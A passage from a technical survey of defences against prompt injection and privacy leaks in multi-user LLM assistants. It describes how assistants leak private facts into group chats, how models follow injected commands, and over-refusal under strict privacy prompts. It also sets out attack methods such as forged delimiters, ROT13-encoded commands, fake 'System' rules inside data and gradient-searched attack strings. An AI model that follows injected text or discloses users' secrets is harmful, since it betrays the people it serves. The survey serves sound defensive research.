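| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 55.2 |

The manifest clearly helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the other two models, the change was small enough to be chance. The baseline prompt already told the model to prefer the person with higher authority, so the manifest mostly restated that rule at greater length. These results suggest that doing so does not reliably help.

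GPT-4o mini did much better with the filter. Qwen3-30B seemed to do slightly worse, though this too could be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the discarded requests sometimes held context the model needed. The filter is also a crude outside control. In the project channel, it would discard the engineer's legitimate request for a build whenever someone more senior had written something. We can therefore infer little from its mixed results about a check on each action, or about visibility, which neither experiment tested.

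Another control changed the job titles so that the person with the most junior title had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that its training had left it with an expectation about seniority that the written rule did not fully override. In a company where an intern owns a release, the model would sometimes follow that expectation instead of the company's policy.

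Access results varied little between the three styles of writing users' names into the text. The test software supplied the names in all three. The access prompt told the model to verify each user's identity, but a model that receives only text cannot do this.

### One reply with many readers

In Muses-Bench each user has a private session and receives a separate reply. A project channel leaves less room for error because everyone reads the same message. MuPPET, by Ruzzetti and colleagues, tests that case with 562 workplace conversations in which an assistant speaks for one member of a 20-person team. The assistant has notes on that person's private talks with colleagues, which mix sensitive facts with useful preferences. Each conversation ends with an ordinary question, and a careless answer would disclose sensitive information.

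In one example, Daniel works in a finance department and has a health condition that makes weekend shifts difficult. He has explained this to four colleagues. In the group chat, another colleague asks his assistant who can take the weekend shift. A good answer would mention that Daniel has little capacity at weekends and leave out the reason.

A second language model judges the answers. It counts a reply as a leak if it states or strongly implies the private fact, and as useful if it draws on at least one of the person's relevant preferences or constraints. This catches more than the access test in Muses-Bench, which mainly looks for marked strings such as passwords and for replies that grant access.

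Ruzzetti and colleagues ran the same conversations one-to-one and in a group to isolate the effect of the group. In the one-to-one version, they told the model that only the person asking would see the answer and that its user did not want to discuss the sensitive topic with that person. In the group version, everybody would see the answer, and a note named the people who should not learn the fact. The table shows the percentage of replies that leaked.

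| Model | One-to-one | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2 | 26.7 |

Six of the seven models leaked more in the group, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro more than doubled. The comparison changes two things at once, because with the group note the model must both match a list of names and write for a larger audience. Real groups also require both, so the result is still relevant in practice, but it does not show which one causes the additional leaks.

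On the full benchmark the models received no such note and had to infer what was private. Gemini 2.5 Pro then leaked in 39 per cent of replies and GPT-5.5 in 49 per cent. Adding strict privacy instructions to the system message cut both rates to about 9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of useful replies, from 75 to 66 per cent for Gemini and from 82 to 66 per cent for GPT-5.5. Another prompt, PrivacyChecker, has the model reason about privacy in explicit steps. With it, GPT-5.5 leaked more often than under the strict instructions (13 per cent) but gave more useful replies (72 per cent). The strict instructions helped small models less. Qwen3 14B still leaked in 51 per cent of replies, down from 65 per cent.

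To find the causes, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked each model simpler questions about 200 of the conversations, such as who was taking part, who already knew the fact and whether the whole group should hear it. When a model that had leaked also failed any of these questions, they attributed the leak to the easiest one it failed. The Llama models mostly lost track of the participants. In most of the leaks by the two frontier models, the model either misjudged what suited the group or answered every question correctly and disclosed the fact anyway. Better understanding of social norms would not by itself prevent the second kind of leak.

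*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026), a smaller experiment, found a similar pattern with only two people present. It gave each of 80 invented people eight personal attributes, four revealed in conversation and four recorded only in a profile. One person then asked the assistant about the other. Models with access to both profiles answered better, but they also used attributes that the other person had never mentioned, in up to 45.3 per cent of answers for one model. A privacy instruction reduced this, but its strictest wording made the assistant refuse questions whose answers were already public. The study used three open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so its rates may not carry over to larger systems.

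### What simulated people leave untested

The users in the access and meeting scenarios of Muses-Bench were played by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by real employees. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o mini, privacy scores hardly changed, but success in scheduling meetings fell by 3 to 28 points because the weaker simulator followed its negotiating instructions less well. The meeting scores therefore depend partly on how well the simulator plays the users. The researchers also asked people to rate the realism of 60 sampled cases, and the average rating was 4.18 out of 5. This suggests that the situations are plausible, but it does not show that real staff would press an assistant in the same way.

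Muses-Bench allows ten rounds and gives its attackers a few scripted strategies, so a high privacy score shows only that a model resists those strategies. It may not resist determined colleagues, who have months to try again and compare answers, know which arguments work in their company, and can each ask one harmless question.

The secrets are artificial too. A password leaks when its characters appear in a reply, and software can search for them. The margin in the project channel can leak through a recommended discount, which Muses-Bench would probably miss because the discount contains no forbidden string. MuPPET counts strong implications as leaks, but relies on a language model to recognise them. It also counts every disclosure of a sensitive fact as a leak, because Daniel is invented and can't be asked whether he would mind. Real people differ on this, and some would rather have the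 team know. Ruzzetti and colleagues add that their conversations are in English, cover only workplaces and may be tidier than real group chats.

These gaps skew the scores in different directions. Persistent attackers and indirect leaks would make real performance worse than the scores, but some of the counted leaks would be harmless if the people whose information leaked did not mind.

### The case for leaving it to judgement

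There is a serious argument for letting the model judge, although the results so far are discouraging. Ruzzetti and colleagues base their test on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether information should be shared depends on the setting and on people's roles and relationships in it. Daniel's colleagues may be told about his health because they help arrange his work. A message to 20 people shouldn't mention his health, but it can include the practical consequence that he can't do weekends.

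An access control list handles this poorly because it attaches names to a document or record, and Daniel's condition came up in conversation and may never have had a record. Someone would have to list every such fact, decide how much detail each colleague may have, and revise the entries whenever Daniel told another person. Few teams would keep that up. A team that tried would probably fall back on a broad prohibition, with the kind of needless refusals that Al-Ratrout and colleagues saw under their strictest wording. A model that understands the situation well could do better than either the list or the prohibition.

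Good judgement on average does not guarantee that nothing leaks. GLM-5.3's privacy score of 98.1 means that about 1.9 per cent of unauthorised users obtained something. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.981<sup>100</sup>, or about 85 per cent. Even at GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 99.9, it would be nearly 10 per cent. The true figure could be lower or higher because real attempts are not independent, and attackers repeat whatever worked rather than choosing attempts at random.

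Companies trust human assistants with salary data even though people also leak secrets. But a human assistant will notice when the same contractor tries a fifth time to get the data, will remember it next month, and can lose their job for leaking it. An attacker can often rehearse on another copy of the same model with little effort, and wording that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the next.

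The strength of the reply depends on what the secret is. In the access scenario of Muses-Bench, the prompt contains both the protected resource and the names of the people who may have it. Ordinary software could compare the requester's login with those names and keep the resource out of the window unless they matched, and Fan and colleagues' system moved this decision out of the model on the same benchmark. A program can make this comparison exactly, so a model's 98 or 99 per cent is a poor substitute. Daniel's health condition comes with no such list, so a company that wants an assistant to speak for him in a group has to rely on some judgement about what to leave out. By default, every model that Ruzzetti and colleagues tested did much worse at this, leaking information in at least 39 per cent of responses.

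## Provenance labels on text and tokens

A model has to identify who wrote each passage before it can apply a permissions table, and a typed name is weak evidence of authorship. A provenance label is a mark, set by trusted software, that records which source or principal a piece of text came from. Its value depends on who sets it, whether the author of the text can forge it, and what enforces it. Most proposed labels rely on the model itself to enforce them, through a learned tendency to treat marked text differently.

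### Marks in the text

The simplest labels are extra characters in the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to mark an outside document. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking puts a symbol between its words, so that "the delivery date" becomes "the^delivery^date". Encoding converts the whole document into a format such as base64, which capable models can read directly. In each case the system message explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

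The researchers tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a hidden instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in about 60 per cent of its summaries. Delimiters halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. However, encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary language tasks, and only GPT-4 performed well with it.

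Delimiters are easy to forge. An attacker who knows which symbol closes the document can type it partway through, so that the rest of his text appears to be outside the document. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against delimiters and suggest random marks that change with every request. An attacker who has to guess *k* characters from a set of *N* succeeds with probability 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about 1 in 7.3 billion for five characters from the 94 on a keyboard. Some encodings can also be forged. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so an attacker can write his command in ROT13 and the defender's software will turn it back into plain English by applying ROT13 again.

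*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) changed the model as well as the prompt. The software takes the developer's instructions and the outside data as separate inputs, joins them with reserved tokens, and removes from the data any text that could imitate those tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples in which the data sometimes contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it. Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. GCG, an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to search for tokens that trigger a chosen output, still succeeded 58 per cent of the time on a Llama model, down from 97 per cent.

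Neither spotlighting nor StruQ held up once attackers adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested them with programs that try an attack text, observe the result and improve the text. Against spotlighting, the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The paper's description of spotlighting mentions only delimiters, so this result may not carry over to datamarking or encoding. Against StruQ, the adaptive attacks succeeded in every case tried.

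Other researchers also found StruQ weaker than first reported. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) used full access to the models' weights to attack StruQ and a related method, SecAlign, and succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that both methods made the models somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims.

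Nasr and colleagues give an example of an attack on StruQ that contains no forged tokens. The data begins with the word "System" and some plausible rules, one of which requires the answer to start with the attacker's word. The model followed the instructions in the data even though the reserved tokens around it were correct.

Ye and colleagues offer role confusion as an explanation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the success rate rose from 2 per cent when the model's internal state showed the least confusion about roles to 70 per cent when it showed the most. When the researchers inserted forged reasoning into a prompt, the attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Rephrasing the same argument so that it no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning reduced the rate to 10 per cent.

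Hines and colleagues compare marks in the text to the control tones in early telephone networks, which traveled on the same line as speech. Callers who could imitate the tones made free calls until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. The researchers wanted a separate channel for language models too, but saw no straightforward way to build one with the architectures of the time.

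### Rotating the embeddings of data

Later designs put the label in the model's arithmetic, where no typed character can imitate it. A token enters the first layer as a vector called its embedding, and in an ordinary model the word "send" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token one of two embeddings. The software that assembles the window marks every segment as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees. It does this by taking the coordinates in pairs:

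(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, *x*<sub>4</sub>, …) → (−*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, −*x*<sub>4</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, …)

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it because the products −*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> cancel in each pair. If the application treats the contractor's document as data, the model rotates every token in it, including any fake delimiter.

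Models must be trained to use the rotation, so Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six of them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples without attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with ordinary embeddings and marked the data with special tokens and a prompt. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part, and gave a high score to models that carried it out only in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score from 45.3 to 71.4 for Qwen3 8B and from 68.7 to 81.0 for Llama 2 7B. Usefulness changed little, apart from a large drop on one of two measures for Mistral 7B.

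The models also resisted hidden commands better. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Ordinary embeddings | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA, attacks in text | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, attacks in code | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ attacks placed after the data | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ attacks placed before and after the data | 45 | 36 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. When the StruQ attacks came after the data, ASIDE cut their success from 47.0 to 8.1 per cent for Qwen3 8B but only from 43.3 to 41.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model still printed the attacker's word in about two cases out of five, even though the label was unforgeable and a simple classifier could tell instructions from data in the model's first layer with perfect accuracy.

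The label did influence the model. When the researchers gave the injected text ordinary embeddings and left everything else unchanged, Llama 3.1 8B carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often. An earlier design, which adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them, did little better on average than ordinary embeddings. All the attacks in these benchmarks were written in advance, so the results do not show how ASIDE would fare against the adaptive attackers that defeated StruQ.

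### Origin labels inside attention

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) go further and let the label change the model's input. In their design, the Provenance-Aware Transformer, the application assigns every token to one of four classes, called rings.

| Ring | Source | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The operator's system message | Absolute authority |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output | Material to build on |
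| 2 | Users' messages and other permitted content | Requests and ordinary context |
| 3 | Outside content the application does not trust | No authority; the model suppresses it |

Token *t*<sub>i</sub> with ring *r*<sub>i</sub> enters the first layer as

*x*<sub>i</sub> = *E*<sub>tok</sub>[*t*<sub>i</sub>] + α *E*<sub>org</sub>[*r*<sub>i</sub>],

where *E*<sub>tok</sub> holds the usual embeddings and *E*<sub>org</sub> holds one learned vector for each ring. The scale α starts at 0.1 and changes during training. Without it, the ring's contribution could fade as the token embeddings grow, because the next step in the network normalises the sum.

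The ring also enters the attention score. When position *i* reads position *j*, the score becomes

*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d* + *B*[*r*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub>].

*B* is a learned table of four rows and four columns that applies throughout the model. For the second stage of training, all its entries start at zero except the two for a token in ring 1 or ring 2 attending to a token in ring 3, which start at −δ. Attention takes the exponential of each score, so subtracting δ multiplies the unnormalised weight by *e*<sup>−δ</sup>. The paper does not give a value for δ. If δ were 10, the factor would be about 1/22,000.

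Training has two stages. In the first, the model trains on 105,000 conversations, exam questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks to learn to use the new components. Two extra terms in the training objective encourage the vectors for rings 0 and 2 to point in different directions and the ring 0 vector to be longer. The second stage uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain a command in ring 3 that the model should ignore. Skipping the first stage barely changed resistance to attack but made the models much less useful.

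The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The middle row is for a model that received the attack-resistance training without rings. In the last two columns, the attacker had the model's weights and optimised an attack string over 2,000 steps.

| Version | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor | GCG | NeuExe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 32.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 | 50.7 | 48.4 |
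| Fine-tuned without rings | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 19.7 |
| With rings | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.87 per cent, but its table gives 1.56. Either way, the rings made a clear difference against NeuExe, while fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the reduction against GCG. To measure usefulness, another model compared each system's answers with those of its undefended version. It chose the ring version's answers 48.8 per cent of the time for Llama 3 8B, 60.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and 42.7 per cent for Mistral 7B, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

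Most of the protection came from the table *B*. When Zhang and colleagues set its entries to zero after training, 68 to 90 per cent of attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded, far more than against the undefended model. The ring vectors alone did not protect the model, although one trained without *B* from the start might have learned to use them better.

The near-zero rates are limited evidence of protection in practice, because the researchers labeled attacks more precisely than an application could. In the second training stage, they inserted an attack into a permitted document and assigned only the attack to ring 3. They describe a similar arrangement for a test with jailbreak prompts, which they put in ring 3 while the legitimate task stayed in other rings. An application that knew which sentence was the attack could delete it, but in practice it knows only that the whole document came from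 outside. If it puts the whole document in ring 3, the model can barely read any of it, and the paper acknowledges that the design suppresses legitimate content in ring 3 as completely as an attack. The usefulness test consisted of general requests, so it does not measure this loss.

The white-box attacks are also weaker evidence than their full access to the weights suggests, because they use existing algorithms, GCG and NeuExe. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against attacks designed specifically to defeat it, and they also recommend using human attackers. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the people in their competition collectively succeeded every time.

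### The labels applied to the project channel

The finance lead and the engineer are both users, so their messages go into ring 2. If either of them types "Email the March ledger to the auditors", the model receives the same tokens with the same ring numbers, so the argument about two identical windows still applies.

No ring suits the contractor's document well. In ring 2, a command hidden in the document has the same label as the finance lead's request. Moving the document to ring 3 stops the command from working, but the assistant can then hardly read the document and can't write a proper summary.

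ASIDE handles the document better because rotated text remains fully readable. But its two-valued label cannot express the engineer's permissions, which depend on the action as well as on who wrote the message. Her message should count as an instruction when she asks for a build, but not when she asks the assistant to send mail outside the company.

Neither design restricts who may learn the profit margin. A label can record that 22 came from the ledger, but the assistant would also need a list of the people allowed to see the figure.

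### A label for each person

Zhang and colleagues note that their architecture allows any number of rings, and Zverev and colleagues suggest adding transformations for more levels. Neither group tested a separate label for each user. Such labels would need little storage. For a company with 5,000 employees and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the origin vectors would take about 20 million numbers and the table *B* another 25 million, together less than 1 per cent of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

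Training is harder, because a vector acquires meaning only through examples that use it. A new employee's vector would have no such examples, and retraining the model whenever someone joined would be impractical. A developer could instead create 16 numbered slots and assign them to users separately in each conversation. For instance, trusted software would assign the engineer's tokens to slot 2, and a developer message would list the rights of slot 2. This resembles the native template that Yang and colleagues sketched, in which each user has a separate role. The difference is that the slot would be part of every token's embedding.

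The training examples would have to shuffle people and rights among the slots, so that the same sentence in the same conversation sometimes required the model to send an email and sometimes to refuse. Three people and five permissions allow 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, permissions tables. The model could not see every table in training, so it would need to learn to look rights up. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on fixed pairs of roles and tasks taught models a shortcut that bypassed the roles. However, the best models in Muses-Bench already apply written rules to named people fairly well. Slots would let them do so without relying on names that anyone can type, though none of the published results discussed here shows how much this would help.

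The attention table would not be enough by itself, even with a row for every person. One entry in *B* sets how strongly the assistant's tokens attend to the contractor's tokens, and it stays the same whatever the assistant is doing. In the channel, the assistant has to read the contractor's document closely for the summary but disregard it when sending mail, which would require two different values.

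Labels also need a rule for text that one person takes from another. Suppose the finance lead copies a paragraph from the contractor's document into her own message. The login record shows that she sent the message, so simple software would label all of it as hers, including a command in the copied paragraph that she may not have noticed. Software could search for copied passages and restore the contractor's label, but it would miss paraphrases.

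The assistant's summaries raise the same difficulty. In a Provenance-Aware Transformer, the model's own output belongs to ring 1, which the model reads without suppression. If an application let the assistant summarise the contractor's document, a request in the document could reappear in the summary as ring 1 text. A cautious rule would label the summary with the names of everyone whose text the model had read before writing it. The label would be accurate, but after a few turns every message in the channel might carry all three names. The finance lead would need a way to endorse a paragraph as her own, and software outside the model would have to track the labels and endorsements.

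### Authenticity and obedience

A digital signature is stronger evidence of authorship than any of these labels. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the contractor altered one word of a message the finance lead had signed, the check would fail.

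But a signature does not make a model behave differently. Software checks it and then has to pass the result to the model as tokens or vectors, like any other label. A signature can establish authenticity, meaning that the label correctly identifies the source of a text, but not obedience, meaning that the model acts as the label requires. The assistant may still wrongly follow a command in a message from the contractor, even if the message is signed and authentic.

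| Label | Who sets it | Can the text's author forge it? | What has to obey it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name before a message | The application | Yes, unless software removes imitations | The model, following its prompt |
| Fixed delimiter | The application | Yes, if the author knows the symbol | The model, following its prompt |
| Random datamarking | The application | Only by a very unlikely guess | The model, following its prompt |
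| StruQ's reserved tokens | The application | Not exactly, but ordinary words can imitate a system message | The model, after fine-tuning |
| ASIDE's rotation | The application | No | The model, after fine-tuning |
| Ring number | The application | No | The model, after fine-tuning, with a learned attention bias |
| Digital signature | The sender's software | Not without the secret key | The program that checks it; the model only through some other label |

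Developers have made great progress in making labels hard to forge, but less in making models follow them. They can calculate in advance how unlikely an attacker is to guess a random mark, but they cannot calculate how likely a text is to make the model disregard its label. They can only try many texts and count how often the model fails. Nasr and colleagues observe that even the best result from such tests shows only that they did not break the defence.

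Training explains why. Suppose the model is choosing between a token that begins a forbidden email and one that begins a refusal, and let *s* be the score of the first minus the score of the second. If these are the only two candidates, the model starts the email with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−s</sup>).

The label affects *s*, but so does everything else in the window. Training lowers *s* on average for examples with the wrong label. The attacker searches for the text that makes *s* as large as possible rather than choosing at random from those examples, and a low average does not limit that maximum. Even if he finds nothing effective, the probability stays above zero as long as *s* is finite.

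The bias in a Provenance-Aware Transformer is also finite. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an architectural guarantee, but a weight multiplied by *e*<sup>−δ</sup> is still positive. An attacker who cannot change a ring number can still try to compensate by raising the content part of the score, *q* · *k*, because his words determine the keys.

Cutting attack success from 32.5 to 0.7 per cent would still be valuable, since other safeguards would have fewer bad actions to catch. But it is not enough for a company that must be certain the contractor's text cannot cause mail to be sent. To give that certainty, the software itself has to enforce the authentic label, for example with a mask that sets the relevant attention weights to exactly zero whatever the text contains.

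## Attention masks and the guarantee of non-interference

The mask that keeps each position from reading later ones adds minus infinity to the later positions' attention scores. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero. The same method can block any other position. Suppose a position gives scores of 2, 1 and 3 to three earlier positions. The exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 20.1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the software masks the third position, its weight becomes zero and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

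An attacker who wrote the text at the third position cannot undo this. Better wording might raise its score from 3 to 300, but adding minus infinity to 300 still gives minus infinity. The finite bias in Zhang and colleagues' design does not guarantee this. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft gates that reduce attention to untrusted text by a different factor in each attention head (one of the parallel attention calculations within a layer). Their strongest automated attacker succeeded 97 per cent of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 10 per cent of the time against the gated version. That is a large improvement, but the protection from an attention weight of exactly zero would not depend on the attacker's skill.

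### Attention as the only path between positions

Zero attention weights guarantee non-interference only if attention is the only way for information to move between positions. This is true in a pure transformer, because the other main step in each layer, a feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately.

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) states the guarantee of non-interference as a theorem. If the software stops every position outside a span of text from reading any position inside it, at every layer and in every head, then replacing the span's content with other text of the same token length will not change any vector outside the span.

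The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vectors outside the span depend only on their own tokens. If they are independent of the span's content after one layer, they remain so after the next, because each combines only with other vectors outside the span. They are therefore still independent of it at the last layer, where the model computes the probabilities for its reply. This is Goguen and Meseguer's non-interference for a span of fixed length and position, and it covers every text an attacker could write there, including untested ones.

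The theorem has two practical conditions. First, the software must block every path, including those through the recurrent layers that some newer models mix with attention. These layers carry a running summary from each position to the next and have no attention weights to mask, so Russinovich runs their calculation a second time and gives the positions outside the span a summary computed as if the span's inputs were absent. Second, the arithmetic must be repeatable. Servers process requests in batches, and rounding can depend on which requests share a batch. One large model, gpt-oss-120B, normally sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and it gave identical results only when every token went through all of them.

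Russinovich checked the software on ten models with four tests:

- Replacing the span's content with other text of the same length must leave every vector outside the span identical to the last bit.
- The total attention from positions outside the span to positions inside it must be exactly zero.
- A document with no marked span must give exactly the same results as it did without the masking software.
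- The model must be unable to answer questions about eight facts that appear only in the span. Without the mask, it answered all eight.

All ten models passed. The first test is much stricter than counting successful attacks, because a single changed bit means the mask is flawed. This test checks the software, and the proof covers the texts that the test did not include.

### A mask for three spans

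Russinovich's mask hides a span from everything else in the window. In the project channel, however, the finance lead's own replies should still be able to use the profit margin, so the mask has to hide it from only some positions, which is easy to get wrong.

Suppose the window holds three spans in this order: F, the finance lead's figure; E, the engineer's message, which everyone in the channel can see; and R, the assistant's reply to the engineer. The obvious mask blocks attention from R to F and changes nothing else.

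| Reader | Reads F? | Reads E? | Reads R? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | yes | no, comes later | no, comes later |
| E | yes | yes | no, comes later |
| R | blocked | yes | yes |

We can follow the figure through the layers by treating each span as one position that holds one number. F starts at 22, and E and R start at 0. At each layer, every position replaces its number with the average of the numbers it may read, including its own.

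| | F | E | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 22 | 16.5 | 5.5 |

At layer 1, E attends to F and picks up 11, half of the margin of 22. At layer 2, R attends to E and picks up 5.5, a quarter of the margin, even though the mask works at both layers and R never attends to F. If the margin were 30, R would hold 7.5, so anyone who could see R's number could multiply it by four to get the margin.

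If the mask also stops E from reading F, E and R stay at 0 through every layer, whatever the figure is. A real model has thousands of numbers at each position and uses unequal weights, but the figure can still travel along such a chain, one step per layer. A developer who checks a mask entry by entry will miss this indirect path. If one position may read a second, and the second may read a third, everyone who will see the first must have permission to see the third.

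One way to guarantee this is to give each position *i* a set *A*(*i*) of the people who may see it, and let position *i* read position *j* only if *A*(*i*) ⊆ *A*(*j*). The condition also holds along chains of reads, because if *i* reads *j* and *j* reads *k*, then *A*(*i*) ⊆ *A*(*j*) ⊆ *A*(*k*). In the example, *A*(F) contains only the finance lead, while *A*(E) and *A*(R) contain all three people. R may therefore read E, but neither R nor E may read F. A later private reply to the finance lead may read all three spans.

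Protecting integrity also requires blocking indirect influence, but the restrictions depend on who wrote the text rather than who may read it. If the contractor must not influence outgoing mail, the positions that determine whether mail is sent must not attend to his document, either directly or through a chain of other positions.

### Contextual Integrity Verification

*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025), a single-author preprint, proposes a hard mask based on where text came from. The system, Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), gives each token one of five trust levels, from highest to lowest: system, user, tool, document and web. It protects each label with an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can compute. If an attacker changes a token, its level or its position, the check fails and the software ends the request. CIV then masks attention by comparing trust levels,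 and needs no retraining.

Gupta tested CIV on Llama 3 8B with two sets of attacks, one of 100 prompts and one of 246. CIV reduced the attack success rate from 54 per cent to zero on the first set and from 48 per cent to zero on the second. The most effective of three existing filters let through 16 and 17 per cent. A soft version of the mask let through 1.2 per cent of attacks. On ten kinds of ordinary task, such as mathematics and translation, 93.1 per cent of the output tokens matched those of the unprotected model. The average response took 9.2 seconds instead of 4.4.

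Zero successes in 346 attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 1 per cent, even if the attacks were a random sample. The attacks were also a fixed set, and an adaptive attacker would look for new ones. The claim of complete protection therefore depends on the proof, which does not match the mask.

According to Gupta's theorem, if position *p* has lower trust than position *q*, the final vector at *q* does not depend on the input at *p*. This would be a form of integrity, since low-trust text could not influence high-trust positions. But the printed mask sets a score to minus infinity when the attending position has lower trust than the source. Suppose a web page with trust 20 is followed by a user's message with trust 80. Under the theorem, the message must not attend to the page, but the mask allows it because 80 is not less than 20. The mask instead blocks low-trust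 text from attending to high-trust text, which protects confidentiality. The proof uses the opposite inequality from the mask at the step where it sets the attention weight to zero.

The formula appears twice in the paper, in the same direction both times. Gupta's code might still use the other direction, so both versions are worth checking to see what they would do. In one of the paper's examples, a system message has trust 100, a user's question has trust 80, and a web page with trust 20 contains a hidden command to end the response with a false "Access Granted" notice. Generated tokens take the lowest trust level that came before them, so the reply has trust 20.

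| Reader | May read under the printed mask | May read under the mask the theorem needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's question (80) | Itself | System message and itself |
| Web page (20) | Itself | System message, question and itself |
| Reply (20) | Web page and itself | Everything |

Under the printed mask, the reply can read the hidden command but not the question it should answer. Reversing the inequality makes the theorem true. But trust falls from the start of this window to the end, so the reversed mask lets every later position read every earlier one, as an ordinary transformer does. The reply can therefore still read the hidden command. Russinovich likewise observes that CIV lets the model read untrusted text while it generates.

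The printed mask could explain some of the reported success. When a user asks the model to reveal its system message, the reply has trust 80, so it cannot attend to the system message, which has trust 100. The model could not follow the system message either, though ordinary mathematics and translation tasks might not show this. Neither version of the mask explains how CIV stopped attacks hidden in web pages, which were also in the test set, so some other feature of the software or the test must account for that result.

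Gupta also describes replacing the model's 20 decoder layers, but Llama 3 8B has 32. The theorem requires the mask at every layer, because information could pass freely between positions in any layer without it.

CIV aims for both integrity and confidentiality, but a single trust ranking cannot provide both. Integrity forbids a position from reading text with lower trust, and confidentiality under this ranking forbids it from reading text with higher trust. If both rules applied, each position could read only text at its own level, so the reply could not combine a user's question with a web page.

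CIV would not separate the people in the project channel in any case. The finance lead, the engineer and the contractor are all users with the same trust level, and Gupta acknowledges that CIV does not address attacks by one user on another. The margin is also unprotected, because it came from the ledger, which is a tool and so ranks below every user, and the printed mask lets any user's message attend to it.

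### Length, position and reused results

Russinovich's theorem fixes the length and position of the hidden span because both can carry information. Suppose the finance lead asks whether the company has approved the contractor's invoice, and the hidden answer is either "Yes" or a long explanation of a dispute. The mask hides the words, but a longer answer still puts the engineer's next message farther from the system message. Many models represent position by the distance between tokens, so their output could change with the length of the answer.

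The remedy is to pad every hidden span to a fixed size. If that size is 64 tokens, for example, an answer of 3 tokens and an answer of 60 have the same effect on the rest of the window. Longer answers need a larger size, and the choice of size then reveals roughly how long the answer is.

Padding alone does not satisfy Goguen and Meseguer's definition, which compares the engineer's view with what she would have seen if the finance lead had never asked. Without the question, the window would contain no hidden span. To make her view the same in both cases, the software would have to reserve a span of the same size even when no one used it, or number the other positions as if the span were absent.

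An optional component of CIV creates a similar leak. It multiplies the update at each position by 0.8 for each higher-trust token in the window, until the combined factor reaches a minimum of 0.01. If the software follows the formula as printed, the number of hidden tokens affects positions that cannot read them, up to about 20 tokens, where the factor reaches its minimum.

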